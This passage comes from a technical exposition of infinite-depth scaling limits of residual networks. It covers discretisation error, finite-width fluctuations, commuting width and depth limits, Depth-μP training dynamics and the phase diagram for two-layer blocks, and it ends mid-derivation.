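Even at 12 blocks, one term of the series accounts for most of the error, but slightly overestimates it because the next term has the opposite sign.

In most networks we don't know the coefficient of 1/L, but we can remove the term without knowing it. If Q_L = Q_∞ + c/L + ..., then doubling the depth halves the 1/L term, so the term cancels in 2Q_(2L) − Q_L. Numerical analysts call this Richardson extrapolation. For the linear network, 2Q_24 − Q_12 is 0.14% below the limit, while Q_24 alone is 2% below it. A single network would need about 350 blocks to come equally close. The method requires only that the error has the form c/L plus smaller terms, which one can check by comparing three or more depths.

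### Strong and weak error

The table concerns an average over random networks. The error in such an average, for example the mean squared size, is called the weak error. The strong error is the typical distance between the path of a particular network and its own limit, the solution of the SDE driven by the same Brownian matrix M.

For an SDE, Euler's method generally has a strong error of order 1/√L, as in Marion and colleagues' bound. During a step of length 1/L, the true path moves by about 1/√L, but Euler's method keeps using the old value of h. The noise that arrives during the step, also of size 1/√L, is therefore multiplied by a coefficient that is off by about 1/√L, giving an error of order 1/L. These errors have random signs, so over L steps they add up to about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. They cancel in an average, leaving a bias of order 1/L² per step and 1/L in total, provided φ and the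 quantity being averaged are smooth enough.

We can calculate both errors for the linear network. Let h(1) be the solution of the SDE at the output. The mean of h_L·h(1)/D is again q(1 + 1/L)^L, so expanding the square gives

E‖h_L − h(1)‖²/D = q(e − (1 + 1/L)^L) ≈ qe/(2L)

The squared strong error therefore equals the size of the weak error in Q_L at every width. Relative to the typical size of the limiting stream, the root-mean-square distance is 20% at 12 blocks and 7% at 96 blocks, where the average of Q_L is off by half a percent. Halving the distance takes four times the depth. Zhang and Hayou prove a bound of order 1/√L whose constant does not depend on width. They need this independence because the usual bound for Euler's method gets worse as the number of coordinates grows.

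The weak error is enough for predicting what a typical random network does, but the strong error matters when following the actual stream of a network whose weights are known. Bounds on averages can also have the slower rate if the proof uses coupled paths. Hayou proves an error bound of order 1/√L for averages of any function that changes at a bounded rate, including functions with kinks.

The rates also depend on the weights being independent. If the initial weights of neighbouring blocks are positively correlated, the driving path can be smoother than Brownian motion. For this case, *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) bounds the largest distance between the Euler path and the limit by a constant times L^(−(α+β−1)), where the exponents α and β, both between 1/2 and 1, measure the smoothness of the parameters and the driving path. The rate approaches 1/L as both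 exponents approach 1 and becomes arbitrarily slow as they approach 1/2.

### What finite width adds

Individual random networks scatter around the average Q_L, and this scatter depends on the width. In the linear network, a block multiplies the squared length of the stream by

1 + 2z/√(LD) + (1/L) × (average of D squared standard Gaussians)

where z, one of those D Gaussians, is the part of the block's random output that points along the stream. Squaring this factor and averaging shows that the mean fourth power of the stream's length grows at each block by the factor

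1 + (2 + 4/D)/L + (1 + 2/D)/L²

After L blocks this compounds to e^(2+4/D) in the limit of large L. The square of the mean squared length grows by e². The relative variance of the squared length (its variance divided by its squared mean) therefore tends to

e^(4/D) − 1 ≈ 4/D

however deep the network is. Each block adds about 4/(LD), and there are L blocks. At D = 1,000, the squared length of a typical network's stream is about 6% away from the average.

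For a single network, this scatter is usually larger than the discretisation error. Its relative size is about 2/√D, compared with 1/(2L) for the error in the mean, so the two are equal at D = 16L², which is a width of about 147,000 for 96 blocks. The scatter also means that measuring the 1/L correction by simulation takes many networks. At D = 1,000, one would have to average roughly 10,000 independent networks at each of the depths 12 and 24 to reduce the standard error of 2Q_24 − Q_12 to the size of its remaining bias, 0.14%.

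Plain deep networks, which have no residual stream, behave very differently. Each layer h_l = W_l h_(l−1) multiplies the squared length by an average of D squared Gaussians, which has mean 1 and variance 2/D, and this variance does not shrink as layers are added. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the logarithm of the squared length is approximately Gaussian with variance 2L/D when depth and width are both large. In ReLU networks, the variance is 5L/D for the squared length of both the gradients and the activations. The table gives the relative variance of the squared length for a width of 1,000 and a fixed starting vector.

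| Depth L | Residual, linear, 1/√L | Plain, linear | Plain, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.0039 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 6.4 | 146 |

In the last row, a few enormous values dominate the average of the plain ReLU networks, and a typical network lies far below it.

A residual stream alone does not prevent this. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, study residual ReLU networks whose stream and branch weights stay fixed as the depth grows, for instance at 1/√2 each. The output size is again roughly log-normal, with a log-variance proportional to L/D. In simulations at width 100, the infinite-width Gaussian prediction was already visibly wrong with 10 layers. The linear example can also be checked against their formula, using a variant in which each neuron randomly uses ReLU or its mirror image. With a stream weight of 1 and a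 squared branch weight of 1/L, the log-variance is about 4/D, plus 2/D from a random input layer, which the linear example does not have.

They introduced this variant because ordinary ReLU makes the calculation harder. In an ordinary residual ReLU network, slightly less than half of the stream's squared length lies in positive coordinates, on average over networks. The factor of one half in the growth of the variance is still exact, because networks with more of their length in positive coordinates add larger outputs, so their streams grow faster. Weighting each network by its squared length therefore raises the average share to exactly one half. The shortfall in the unweighted average is of order 1/D in each layer, so at fixed branch weights its total effect over L layers is of order L/D. The paper's limit theorem for ordinary ReLU relies on a conjecture, supported by simulations, about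 how close to uniform the stream's directions are.

### When the width and depth limits commute

In the linear residual network, the error of the infinite limit has one part that depends on 1/L and another that depends on 1/D. Neither grows with the ratio L/D, so it does not matter which of the two goes to infinity first. Hayou and Yang proved the same for ReLU networks with 1/√L branches at initialisation. Each coordinate of the stream tends to a Gaussian whose variance grows like e^(s/2), and different coordinates become independent, as long as width and depth both go to infinity, in any order or ratio. The root-mean-square error of the covariance q(a,b) is at most

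C (1/√D + 1/√L)

where C depends only on the inputs. In practical terms, a calculation that takes the width to infinity first is still valid for a network about as deep as it is wide, if both are large.

Hayou and Yang checked this by simulating 10,000 networks for each of several combinations of width and depth from 5 to 500. The distribution of a single coordinate came closer to the predicted Gaussian as width and depth grew, while plain networks with 500 layers of width 500 had heavy tails. Width mattered much more than depth, although the two enter the bound in the same way. Hayou and Yang guessed that the depth term has a much smaller constant. For a starting variance of 1, the output variance of a network with L blocks at infinite width is (1 + 1/(2L))^L, which is 1.61 for five blocks and 1.65 in the limit of infinite depth.

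Hayou (2023), in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, improved the bound to C (1/√D + 1/L). The earlier proof took the depth to infinity first, at fixed width, so its bound included the strong error of discretising an SDE. The later proof takes the width to infinity first, which makes the covariances deterministic and reduces the problem to Euler's method for an ODE, with an error of order 1/L. The series for the variance agrees with this. Its relative error is −1/(8L) to first order, which gives −2.5% at five blocks, compared with an exact value of −2.3%.

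Yao and colleagues give a bound for more general activation functions that also covers the backward pass. The squared distance between a coordinate's distribution in the network and its distribution in the limit is at most C(1/D + 1/L), so the distance is at most of order 1/√D + 1/√L. At infinite width, the forward pass converges faster than this bound implies, because both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviations that differ by order 1/L, which makes the squared distance of order 1/L².

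Hayou's 2023 paper also allows a different multiplier β_l for each block. If the squares of the multipliers add up to 1 and no single block dominates, the covariances still follow the same ODE. The layer time of a block is the sum of the squared multipliers up to that block, so a block with a larger multiplier takes a longer step. For ReLU, the expected squared size of the stream grows by exactly the product of the factors 1 + β_l²/2, at any width. Expanding the logarithm of this product gives e^(1/2) with a relative correction of about −(1/8) Σ β_l⁴. With the sum of the squares fixed, the correction is smallest in size when all multipliers are equal, which agrees with Hayou's result that equal multipliers minimise his error bound.

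All these results concern untrained networks. Zhang and Hayou have since shown that the limits also commute during training in linear residual networks, although they commute in the root-mean-square sense only if one caps the size of each gradient step.

### Depth and width growing together

For plain networks, the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits do not commute. If width goes to infinity first, the fluctuations in each layer vanish before they can accumulate, but if width and depth grow in proportion, the fluctuations accumulate and the limit is random. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) describes this joint limit.

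Ordinary ReLU has no useful limit of this kind, because the correlation between any two inputs jumps to 1 within a vanishing fraction of the depth. Li and colleagues therefore make the activation function more nearly linear as the network grows, a technique known as shaping. They give it slope 1 + a₊/√D for positive inputs and 1 + a₋/√D for negative ones, with fixed numbers a₊ and a₋. Each layer then distorts the vector only a little, and the distortions add up over a number of layers proportional to D. The natural clock is τ = l/D, which runs from 0 to L/D, and the correlation c of two inputs follows the SDE

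dc = [ν(c) − ½c(1 − c²)] dτ + (1 − c²) dB

ν(c) = ((a₊ − a₋)²/2π) (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)

If a₊ and a₋ differ by 1, ν is exactly the right-hand side of the correlation equation for residual ReLU networks, so a residual network with 1/√L branches and a plain network with shaped ReLU increase the correlation between inputs in the same way. The other two terms are the accumulated random fluctuations. They do not depend on the activation function and also appear in a plain linear network. They are missing from the limit of the residual network because the variance of its fluctuations over the whole depth is only of order 1/D.

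The power of D in the slopes has to be exactly 1/2. Li and colleagues prove that with a smaller power the correlation still jumps to 1, and with a larger one the limit is that of a linear network. They compared the SDE with 8,192 simulated networks of depth and width 150, whose inputs started with a correlation of 0.3. The SDE closely matched the distribution of output correlations, whereas the infinite-width equation, which keeps only ν, predicts a single value.

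The same happens in residual networks where every block shrinks the stream by a constant factor and adds a branch of fixed weight that restores its size. As Hayou points out, the contribution of early blocks then decays exponentially with depth, much as in a plain network, and with a shaped activation function the joint limit is random. Shrinking each block's share of the stream as blocks are added makes the limits commute.

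With many inputs, a plain network needs even more width. In *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li considers the covariance matrix of m inputs in a plain linear network. The matrix's eigenvalues diffuse and repel each other, and when m is large their spread depends on mL/D instead of L/D. A plain network can therefore be wide enough for its depth that its effect on one input is almost deterministic, while the covariance matrix of a thousand inputs is still far from its infinite-width value.

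## Training with 1/√depth branches

After a gradient step, the blocks of a network are no longer independent. If each block has a single weight matrix, the step only adds a term of order 1/L to the residual stream at each layer, and these terms become a drift in the infinite-depth limit.

### What one gradient step adds

Take the network from the previous section,

h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/√L) W_l φ(h_(l−1))

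with output f = v · h_L/D, where v is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to f, and let g_l be D times the derivative of f with respect to h_l. The factor D keeps the coordinates of g_l at order 1 for any width. By the chain rule, gradient descent replaces W_l with

W_l − (ηχ/(D√L)) g_l φ(h_(l−1))ᵀ

The added matrix is a column times a row. It measures how much its input overlaps with the old features φ(h_(l−1)) and writes the result along g_l. If primes mark the values on the next forward pass, the stream now follows

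h′_l = h′_(l−1) + (1/√L) W_l φ(h′_(l−1)) − (ηχ/L) κ_l g_l

κ_l = φ(h_(l−1)) · φ(h′_(l−1))/D

where W_l is still the initial matrix. The last term has a factor of 1/L because the multiplier 1/√L enters twice, as in the earlier one-number example. A block's learned contribution is therefore about √L times smaller than its initial random one, but the learned contributions are aligned, so the totals are comparable.

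As L grows, the recursion becomes an SDE with a drift,

dh′ = dM φ(h′) − ηχ κ(s) g(s) ds

where M is the matrix of Brownian motions that describes the initial weights. Zhang and Hayou derive this equation for linear networks of finite width. After k steps the drift has k terms, one for each earlier step. If the steps used different inputs, κ compares the features of the current input with those of an earlier one, so training on one example moves the stream of another to the extent that their features overlap.

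### How Yang and colleagues arrived at Depth-μP

Many scaling rules have an infinite-depth limit, so the existence of a limit is not enough to choose one. For a multiplier L^(−a) and weight changes proportional to L^(−γ), the conditions of Yang and colleagues described earlier leave only the rules with a + γ = 1 and a between 1/2 and 1. All of these rules learn features in the limit.

To choose among these rules, Yang and colleagues added a criterion they call feature diversity. For a above 1/2, the initial random contributions add up to order L^(1/2−a), which vanishes, so only the smooth drift remains. The streams at two layers a small fraction δ of the depth apart then differ by about δ. At a = 1/2 the random contributions do not vanish, and the streams differ by about √δ. For layers 1% of the depth apart, the difference is about 10% instead of 1%. Yang and colleagues call the smoother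 limits redundant because nearby layers compute almost the same thing. Only a = γ = 1/2, which they named Depth-μP, avoids this. It combines a 1/√L multiplier with a learning rate that is constant in depth for plain gradient descent and proportional to 1/√L for Adam.

Training correlates the blocks, but under Depth-μP the multiplier can remain 1/√L. The initial matrices are independent, and training changes each of them only by order 1/√L. The part that the blocks have in common is therefore of order 1/√L, and the multiplier reduces it to 1/L, as in Euler's method. Stronger correlation would seem to require a multiplier of 1/L. For example, if every block had the same matrix W, the output with a 1/√L multiplier would be (I + W/√L)^L h_0, which can explode.

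It is less obvious that one should maximise feature diversity. Yang and colleagues support the choice with an experiment on activation functions. Among functions that scale in proportion to their input, such as ReLU, they find that the absolute value gives the most diverse features, and networks that used it performed significantly better. They also trained networks with thousands of blocks under Depth-μP and found that good learning rates carried over from shallower ones. Their argument covers only blocks with one weight matrix, and they found that it does not hold for blocks with two.

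### The limiting equation for a trained network

Bordelon and colleagues arrived at the same scaling independently and derived the limit for the whole course of training. At infinite width, the coordinates of the stream behave like independent copies of one random process, so we need to describe only a single coordinate h. In their equation it depends on the layer time s, the input x and the training time t:

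h(s; x, t) = h(0; x, t) + ∫₀ˢ du(s′; x, t) + η₀γ₀ ∫₀ˢ ds′ ∫₀ᵗ dt′ ∫ dx′ C(s′; x, x′; t, t′) g(s′; x′, t′)

The stream at layer time s is its starting value, plus Brownian noise from the initial weights, plus a drift. The drift is a sum of the backward gradients g over all earlier layers, earlier moments of training and training inputs, weighted by nonrandom coefficients C. The constant η₀ is the learning rate with its dependence on width removed, and γ₀ controls how much the features change during training.

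The covariance of the noise u is the feature kernel, the average of φ(h)φ(h′) over coordinates, where h and h′ may come from different inputs and training times. The noise at the start of training is correlated with the noise a hundred steps later because both come from the same initial matrices. A similar equation, running from the output back to the input, gives g.

These equations have to be solved together, because the kernels determine the distributions of h and g, which in turn determine the kernels. For the untrained network, the equations reduced to an ODE for one variance. During training, h and g are generally not Gaussian and the equations do not reduce this way. At finite depth, one can solve them approximately by random sampling, but the computation required grows with the cube of the number of training steps. Bordelon and colleagues describe their derivation as rigorous by the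 standards of physics, not as a formal proof. They hold the number of training steps fixed while width and depth grow.

The problem becomes much easier in the lazy regime, where γ₀ goes to zero and the features stay at their initial values. Training then depends only on the tangent kernel

K(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ G(s; x, x′) Φ(s; x, x′) ds

where Φ is the initial feature kernel and G is the corresponding average of products of gradients. K(x, x′) says how much a small step on x′ changes the output for x. For each pair of inputs, Φ and G come from ordinary differential equations in layer time, which one can solve numerically.

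### A linear network after one step

Linear networks can be solved even when they learn features, because h and g remain Gaussian. Take φ(x) = x, one training example with target y, and the loss (f − y)²/2. The first and last weights stay fixed, as in Zhang and Hayou. Let q be the mean squared coordinate of h_0. At infinite width the untrained network outputs zero, so χ = −y.

The update of block l changes the output by ηy/L times the mean squared coordinate of h_(l−1) times that of g_l. At initialisation these are q(1 + 1/L)^(l−1) and (1 + 1/L)^(L−l). Their product is the same for every block, and effects that involve the updates of several blocks vanish at infinite width. After one step the output is therefore

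f = ηyq (1 + 1/L)^(L−1)

which tends to ηyqe, the limit that Zhang and Hayou prove. Expanding in 1/L gives

f = ηyqe (1 − 3/(2L) + 47/(24L²) − ...)

The output is 11% below its limit with 12 blocks and 1.5% below with 96. The coefficient of 1/L is −3/2, three times the −1/2 for the squared size of the untrained stream. When a block's own weights change, the signal passes through only the other L − 1 blocks at their initial values, and the missing factor lowers the output by a further fraction 1/L.

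Bordelon and colleagues solved a similar example for the stream itself. They computed how its mean squared coordinate changes at each layer time after one step and compared the result with simulated linear networks of width 1,000. The infinite-depth formula accurately predicted the simulated changes at depths of about 100.

### Reusing the weights in the backward pass

The drift in the SDE points along g, which depends on the noise because backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the forward pass's matrix W_l. For an untrained network, replacing the backward matrices with independent copies causes an error that disappears as the width grows, as the previous section described. Yao and colleagues ask whether this replacement remains valid during training.

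The assumption that the backward pass uses a matrix independent of W_l fails at infinite width after a single training step. The stream entering block l then contains updates from earlier blocks, which point along gradients that have already passed through W_lᵀ. When block l multiplies this stream by W_l, it produces a term proportional to W_l W_lᵀ g_l. Because W_l W_lᵀ averages to the identity, this term has a nonzero average along g_l. If the backward matrix were independent of W_l, that average would be zero.

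Yao and colleagues calculate that this coupling is of order 1/L² per layer and 1/L in total, so it disappears at infinite depth. They therefore propose a limit they call neural feature dynamics, in which the forward and backward noises are independent but the covariances change with training. They state in Theorem 5.6 that the network's output after any fixed number of steps converges in probability to the output of this limit if the width goes to infinity first and then the depth. They assume that φ, its derivative and the derivative of the loss change at bounded rates, that the limiting equations have a solution, and that the covariance matrices across training steps stay bounded away from singular. In networks with four hidden layers, they found that the smallest eigenvalues of these matrices stayed positive but came close to zero at width 512.

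Corollary 5.7 also shows that the squared distance between the distribution of a coordinate at depth L and its limit is at most C/L, so the distance itself is at most of order 1/√L. The total coupling has a mean square of at most C/L², so it would be the smaller of the two errors.

The linear network is a counterexample to the claim that the coupling disappears. If block l is updated along a gradient g̃_l computed with independent backward matrices, the effect on the output depends on the overlap g_l · g̃_l/D with the true gradient g_l. The two gradients share only the output vector v, so the overlap is 1 instead of (1 + 1/L)^(L−l). Summing over blocks gives an output of ηyq((1 + 1/L)^L − 1), which tends to ηyq(e − 1), whereas the true gradient gives ηyqe in the limit.

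| Depth L | Output with reused weights, divided by ηyq | Output with independent backward weights, divided by ηyq | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.250 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.953 | 1.441 | 26% |
| 16 | 2.483 | 1.638 | 34% |
| 100 | 2.678 | 1.705 | 36% |
| ∞ | 2.718 | 1.718 | 37% |

The discrepancy grows with depth. It remains if we also train the first and last weights, as Yao and colleagues do. To first order in η, the infinite-depth output is then 3e with reused weights and 2e with independent ones, in the same units.

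Yao and colleagues underestimate the coupling because they include only the update of block l − 1, while the stream carries the updates of all earlier blocks. Each update is of order 1/L and contains a small part proportional to W_lᵀ g_l/√L. Together, these parts contribute a term of order 1/√L to the stream, which becomes order 1/L after block l multiplies it by W_l/√L. This is as large as the ordinary drift, so the coupling adds up to order 1 over L blocks.

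Yang and colleagues had kept this term in their own infinite-depth equations for linear networks. They write every coordinate of the stream as a sum of independent Gaussian variables and follow the coefficients through depth and training. In the example above, their equations give a drift of

ηyq (1 + s) e^s g(s) ds

The 1 in the bracket comes from each block's own update, and the s comes from the coupling, which builds up as the stream passes through more updated blocks. Over the whole network, the coupling adds exactly the missing ηyq to the output. Yang and colleagues prove convergence to these equations for depths that are powers of two, assuming the equations have a solution. For nonlinear networks, Bordelon and colleagues account for the same dependence through response functions, which measure how the stream changes when the backward signal changes slightly.

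Assuming independence still gives the correct sizes of h and g at initialisation, and therefore the correct tangent kernel. In the linear example the tangent kernel is K = ∫₀¹ e^(1−s) qe^s ds = qe, and ηyK is the exact output after one step. The approximation fails when one follows the updated stream forward through matrices that already shaped the update. It would become exact with a multiplier of 1/L, because the two factors of W_l in the coupling would each carry 1/L instead of 1/√L, making the coupling of order 1/L² per layer, which is the order that Yao and colleagues assign to it here.

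Their experiment seems at first to support independence under Depth-μP. They trained networks of width 128 with up to 16 layers on CIFAR-10, using either ordinary backpropagation or a backward pass with its own copy of the weights. This copy was initialized independently and then received the same updates as the forward weights. The two methods gave clearly different loss curves in plain networks and in residual networks without the 1/√L multiplier. Under Depth-μP, the curves were close even at moderate depths, and closer at width 256.

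But different networks can have similar losses. In the linear example with 16 blocks, independent backward weights weaken the first step by a third, but the step still moves the output towards its target, and later steps can make up the difference. The experiment suggests that training under Depth-μP works well with inexact gradients, but an equation that predicts the network's output after a given number of steps has to include the coupling.

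### Commuting limits and rare explosions

The calculations so far take the width to infinity before the depth. Zhang and Hayou prove for linear networks that the order does not matter during training either, if one clips the gradients. Their form of clipping shrinks any step that would change the weights of all blocks together by more than a fixed distance. For any fixed number of steps T, the root-mean-square difference between the network's output and its limit is then at most

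C_T (1/√D + 1/√L)

where C_T depends on neither width nor depth. The bound holds for any ratio of L to D.

The proof first compares the network with an SDE of the same width. The usual error bound for Euler's method applies to one starting vector chosen in advance. After training, however, new contributions enter the stream at every layer, in directions that depend on the random matrices. Zhang and Hayou therefore prove the width-independent bound of order 1/√L from the previous section for all starting vectors at once. They then carry this bound from one training step to the next and let the width go to infinity.

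The width term in the bound cannot shrink faster, because before training the limiting output is zero, while a finite network has a typical output of √(q(1 + 1/L)^L/D).

Without clipping, the output after one step still converges in probability, meaning that the chance of it lying more than any given distance from the limit goes to zero. But at every fixed width, its mean square goes to infinity with depth. Both can be true even for a stream of one number, where the output is v h_0 times the product of the factors 1 + W_l/√L. If v and h_0 lie between 1 and 2 and every W_l lies between √L/4 and √L/2, then every factor is at least 1.25 and the output is at least 1.25^L. The gradient is similarly large, so the step overshoots and changes each factor by roughly −η × 1.25^(2L)/L. The new output is a product of L factors of about this size, and its square is roughly 1.25^(4L²), or e^(0.89L²), up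 to factors that matter less at large depth.

Such draws of the weights have a probability of about e^(−L²/32), again up to less important factors, which is not small enough to compensate. With 100 blocks, η = 1 and q = 1, the probability is below 10^(−222), yet these draws alone contribute more than 10^3,100 to the mean square. For larger widths, Zhang and Hayou apply the same argument to one entry of each weight matrix.

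No experiment would encounter such a network, but the divergence matters for the theory because the mean squared output of networks trained by plain gradient descent then has no expansion of the form Q_∞ + c/L. One therefore has to clip the gradients, as practitioners often do anyway, or make statements about typical networks instead of averages.

### Measured rates

Both convergence proofs bound the error by a term of order 1/√L. In the linear example, the error after one step was of order 1/L, and experiments suggest this faster rate is more typical.

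Bordelon and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps with batches of 32 images. They approximated the unknown limit by the average prediction of networks of width 512 and depth 128, and measured the error against that average. In wide networks the error fell roughly like 1/L as the depth L grew, but extra depth hardly helped in narrow networks, where most of the error came from the limited width.

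They do not state whether this error is squared. If it is, the underlying error falls only like 1/√L. For the untrained tangent kernel, they say that the squared error falls like 1/L², so the error itself is of order 1/L. Using a finite-depth network as the reference also makes the error appear to fall too quickly near the reference depth. If the true error is c/L, a network with 64 blocks differs from a 128-block reference by only half of its distance from the actual limit.

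Zhang and Hayou measured the root-mean-square error itself and used much larger networks. They trained linear residual networks for 15 steps on an artificial regression task with 128 examples. As a reference, they averaged the outputs of networks with five ratios of width to depth, each with a smaller dimension of 3,072. They then varied either width or depth while holding the other at 12,288. The error fell like D^(−1/2) as the width grew. As the depth grew, the error fell with an exponent that approached 1 after the first few training steps, but it levelled off at depths where the effect of finite width dominated. They fitted the depth exponent only to the falling part of the curve.

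The levelling off is unsurprising, because at a width of 12,288 an error of order 1/√D is about 1%, the same size as the depth correction at around 170 blocks in the one-step example. In deeper networks of this width, the randomness of the initial weights would hide the depth correction unless one averaged over many networks.

The same researchers tested whether the limits also commute in cases their theorem doesn't cover. As linear networks grew at each of the five ratios of width to depth, their outputs approached a common value, both on the regression task and after two epochs on HIGGS, a classification dataset from particle physics. Residual networks with ReLU, tanh and three other activation functions behaved the same way over 10 training steps, with the smaller of width and depth between 32 and 256. Nobody has yet proved that the limits commute for nonlinear networks with 1/√L branches.

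## Two-layer blocks, the 1/depth multiplier and its error bounds

Each block in the previous section had a single weight matrix, so its output was a linear function of its own weights. A transformer's perceptron block has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Training barely changes what the neurons inside such a block respond to when the multiplier is 1/√L, but it does change what they respond to when the multiplier is 1/L. The infinite-depth limit with the 1/L multiplier is a deterministic ODE.

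### Why 1/√L makes a two-layer block lazy

Dey and colleagues explain the effect with a stream of one number and blocks that multiply it by two weights in turn:

h_l = h_(l−1) + β w₂ w₁ h_(l−1)

If a training step changes the weights by Δw₁ and Δw₂, the block's contribution to the stream changes by

β h_(l−1) (w₂ Δw₁ + w₁ Δw₂ + Δw₁ Δw₂)

As before, each block has to contribute a change of order 1/L, so each weight has to move by about 1/(βL). With β = 1/L, the weights move by order 1 and all three terms in the bracket are of similar size. With β = 1/√L, the weights move by only 1/√L, so the product Δw₁ Δw₂ is smaller than the other two terms by a factor of √L. It is about 10% of their size at 100 blocks and 1% at 10,000. In a deep enough network, the block is then lazy, meaning that it is effectively linear in its weight changes.

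The cause is the size of the initial random weights. A change in w₁ reaches the stream multiplied by βw₂, and this factor is √L times larger with a 1/√L multiplier than with 1/L, so a tiny change in w₁ is enough to move the output and a larger one would move it too far. The same holds for any block with a fixed number of layers. In an expansion of the block's output in powers of the weight changes, each additional power brings another factor of 1/√L. Dey and colleagues also simulated the one-number model. With a 1/√L multiplier, the relative difference between the actual change and its linear part fell as 1/√L, as predicted, but with a 1/L multiplier it did not vanish.

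The problem does not arise for the one-matrix blocks that Yang and colleagues studied, because Wφ(h) is linear in W under any multiplier. Bordelon and colleagues show that, despite this laziness, networks with several layers per block and 1/√L branches have a well-defined limit in width and depth, as long as the number of layers per block stays fixed.

The input to a neuron, u·h, can change because training changes the neuron's weights u or because training in earlier blocks changes the stream h. Chizat calls the first a local update and the second a global one. In a lazy block, only the local update vanishes. The neuron's activity still changes, and the network's output is still a nonlinear function of all the weight changes together. Laziness in a block is therefore a milder condition than the lazy regime of very wide networks, where the whole network becomes linear in its weights. A scaling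 rule has *maximal local updates* if the local updates do not vanish as the network grows, while the loss falls at a rate that does not depend on the network's size.

Yao and colleagues found the same problem. In the first version of their paper, *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics* (December 2025), they reported that learning in the first layer of a two-layer block collapses at a rate of 1/√L. They proposed raising that layer's learning rate by a factor of √L and tested this on CIFAR-10. The revised version analyses only one-layer blocks and lists multi-layer blocks among the cases it does not cover.

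In the one-number model, this correction seems to have a drawback. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to h_l, gradient descent changes w₁ by −ηβw₂h_(l−1)g, which changes the stream by −ηβ²w₂²h²_(l−1)g. Because w₂ is squared, the changes from all the blocks have the same direction, and with β = 1/√L their total is of order η. Raising the learning rate by √L raises the total to order √L η, so the base learning rate would have to fall again as the network gets deeper. If the backward pass used an independent copy of w₂, the changes would have random directions and their total would stay at order η even at the higher learning rate. But the linear example in the previous section showed that this replacement is not valid during training with 1/√L branches.

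### The phase diagram

To find out which initial scales allow maximal local updates, Chizat writes a network with two-layer blocks as

h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/(LM)) Σ_j v_j ρ(u_j · h_(l−1)/D)

The entries of u_j start with a standard deviation of about √D, which gives the neurons inputs of order 1. The entries of v_j start with standard deviation σ. The important quantity is the residual scale σ/(LM), which combines the branch multiplier with the initial size of the output weights. A 1/√L multiplier with output weights of the usual size, 1/√M, corresponds to σ = √(LM). A 1/L multiplier with the same output weights corresponds to σ = √M, which is of order √D if M is proportional to D.

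Let b be the backward signal, the gradient with respect to the stream, rescaled so that its coordinates are of order 1. Gradient descent moves u_j by an amount proportional to v_j·b/D, which is initially a random number of size σ/√D. With a learning rate η_u, the input to neuron j therefore moves by about η_u σ/√D. The neuron writes the resulting change into the stream along v_j. Leaving out factors of order 1, the sum over all LM neurons is

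(η_u/(LM)) Σ_j v_j (v_j·b/D) ≈ η_u (σ²/D) b

The random vector v_j appears twice in each term, so the contributions add up along b instead of cancelling. To keep the total bounded, η_u can be at most of order D/σ², and the local update is then at most of order

η_u σ/√D = √D/σ

This vanishes if σ is much larger than √D. For smaller σ, another limit applies. After a few steps, v_j has a learned part along b, which makes v_j·b/D of order 1 regardless of σ. The learning rate η_u must then be of order 1, and the local updates are also of order 1. The table gives the resulting regimes for shapes in which D is at most proportional to LM.

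| Residual scale | Random movement of the untrained stream | Local updates | Infinite-depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below √D/(LM) | Vanishes | Order 1 | Mean ODE, as if all v_j started at zero |
| √D/(LM) | √(D/(LM)), vanishes | Order 1 | Mean ODE |
| Between √D/(LM) and 1/√(LM) | Vanishes, but more slowly | Vanish | Lazy ODE |
| 1/√(LM) | Order 1 | Vanish | SDE |

The residual stream explodes before training if the output weights are above the last of these scales. For D = M = 1,000 and L = 100, the output weights have σ ≈ 32 at the second scale and σ ≈ 316 at the last. The neurons' local updates are ten times smaller at the last scale than at the second.

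Chizat singles out √D/(LM) because it is the largest scale with maximal local updates. At smaller scales, two neurons in the same block that start with the same input weights u_j remain copies of each other throughout training, because their output weights also start out effectively equal. At √D/(LM) they usually develop differently. Yang and colleagues also used diversity to choose a scaling rule, but they measured it between neighbouring layers rather than between neurons within a block.

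When M is proportional to D, CompleteP uses the scale √D/(LM). Chizat's version also covers other shapes. For instance, if M doubles while D stays the same, the entries of the output matrix, including all multipliers, should be halved rather than divided by √2. The lazy ODE regime exists only if the block's average over its random weights is zero, because otherwise a larger scale would amplify that average and the stream would explode.

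### The Mean ODE

To derive the limit, we keep D fixed and write φ(h; z) for the output of one unit with weights z. For a neuron, z is the pair (u, v). With a 1/L multiplier, the stream follows

h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/(LM)) Σ_j φ(h_(l−1); z_(j,l))

A short stretch of layer time ds contains LM ds units. The stream barely changes over this stretch, so the units together add ds times their average output. As L grows, the number of units in the stretch goes to infinity even if M is fixed, and the average tends to an expectation:

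dh/ds = E[φ(h(s); Z_k(s))]

Here Z_k(s) is a random vector with the distribution of a unit's weights at layer time s after k training steps. The backward signal b(s) follows a similar equation from the output to the input. Both h(s) and b(s) are deterministic, although Z_k(s) is random. Gradient descent changes Z_k(s) by an amount that depends only on Z_k(s) and on h(s) and b(s) for the training examples. In the limit, the only randomness in a unit's path through training therefore comes from its own initial weights.

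The earlier comparison with Euler's method failed for independent initial weights because neighbouring blocks were unrelated. Chizat avoids this problem by noting that the equation for h depends only on the distribution of Z_k(s) at each s. We can therefore treat a unit as starting with the same random weights ξ at every layer time, Z_0(s) = ξ, without changing any of the expectations. Since h(s) and b(s) vary smoothly with s, so do the updates, and Z_k(s) remains smooth in s after any number of steps. The real network's weights still jump from block to block, but their distribution changes smoothly, which is enough for the comparison with Euler's method.

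Suppose the stream is one number and each unit computes v u h, with u and v initially independent standard Gaussians. Then E[uv] = 0, so the untrained stream does not move. Let χ be the slope of the loss at the output, which we take to be constant, and let c = −ηχh_0. After one gradient step, u becomes u + cv and v becomes v + cu. The average product is now

E[(u + cv)(v + cu)] = 2c

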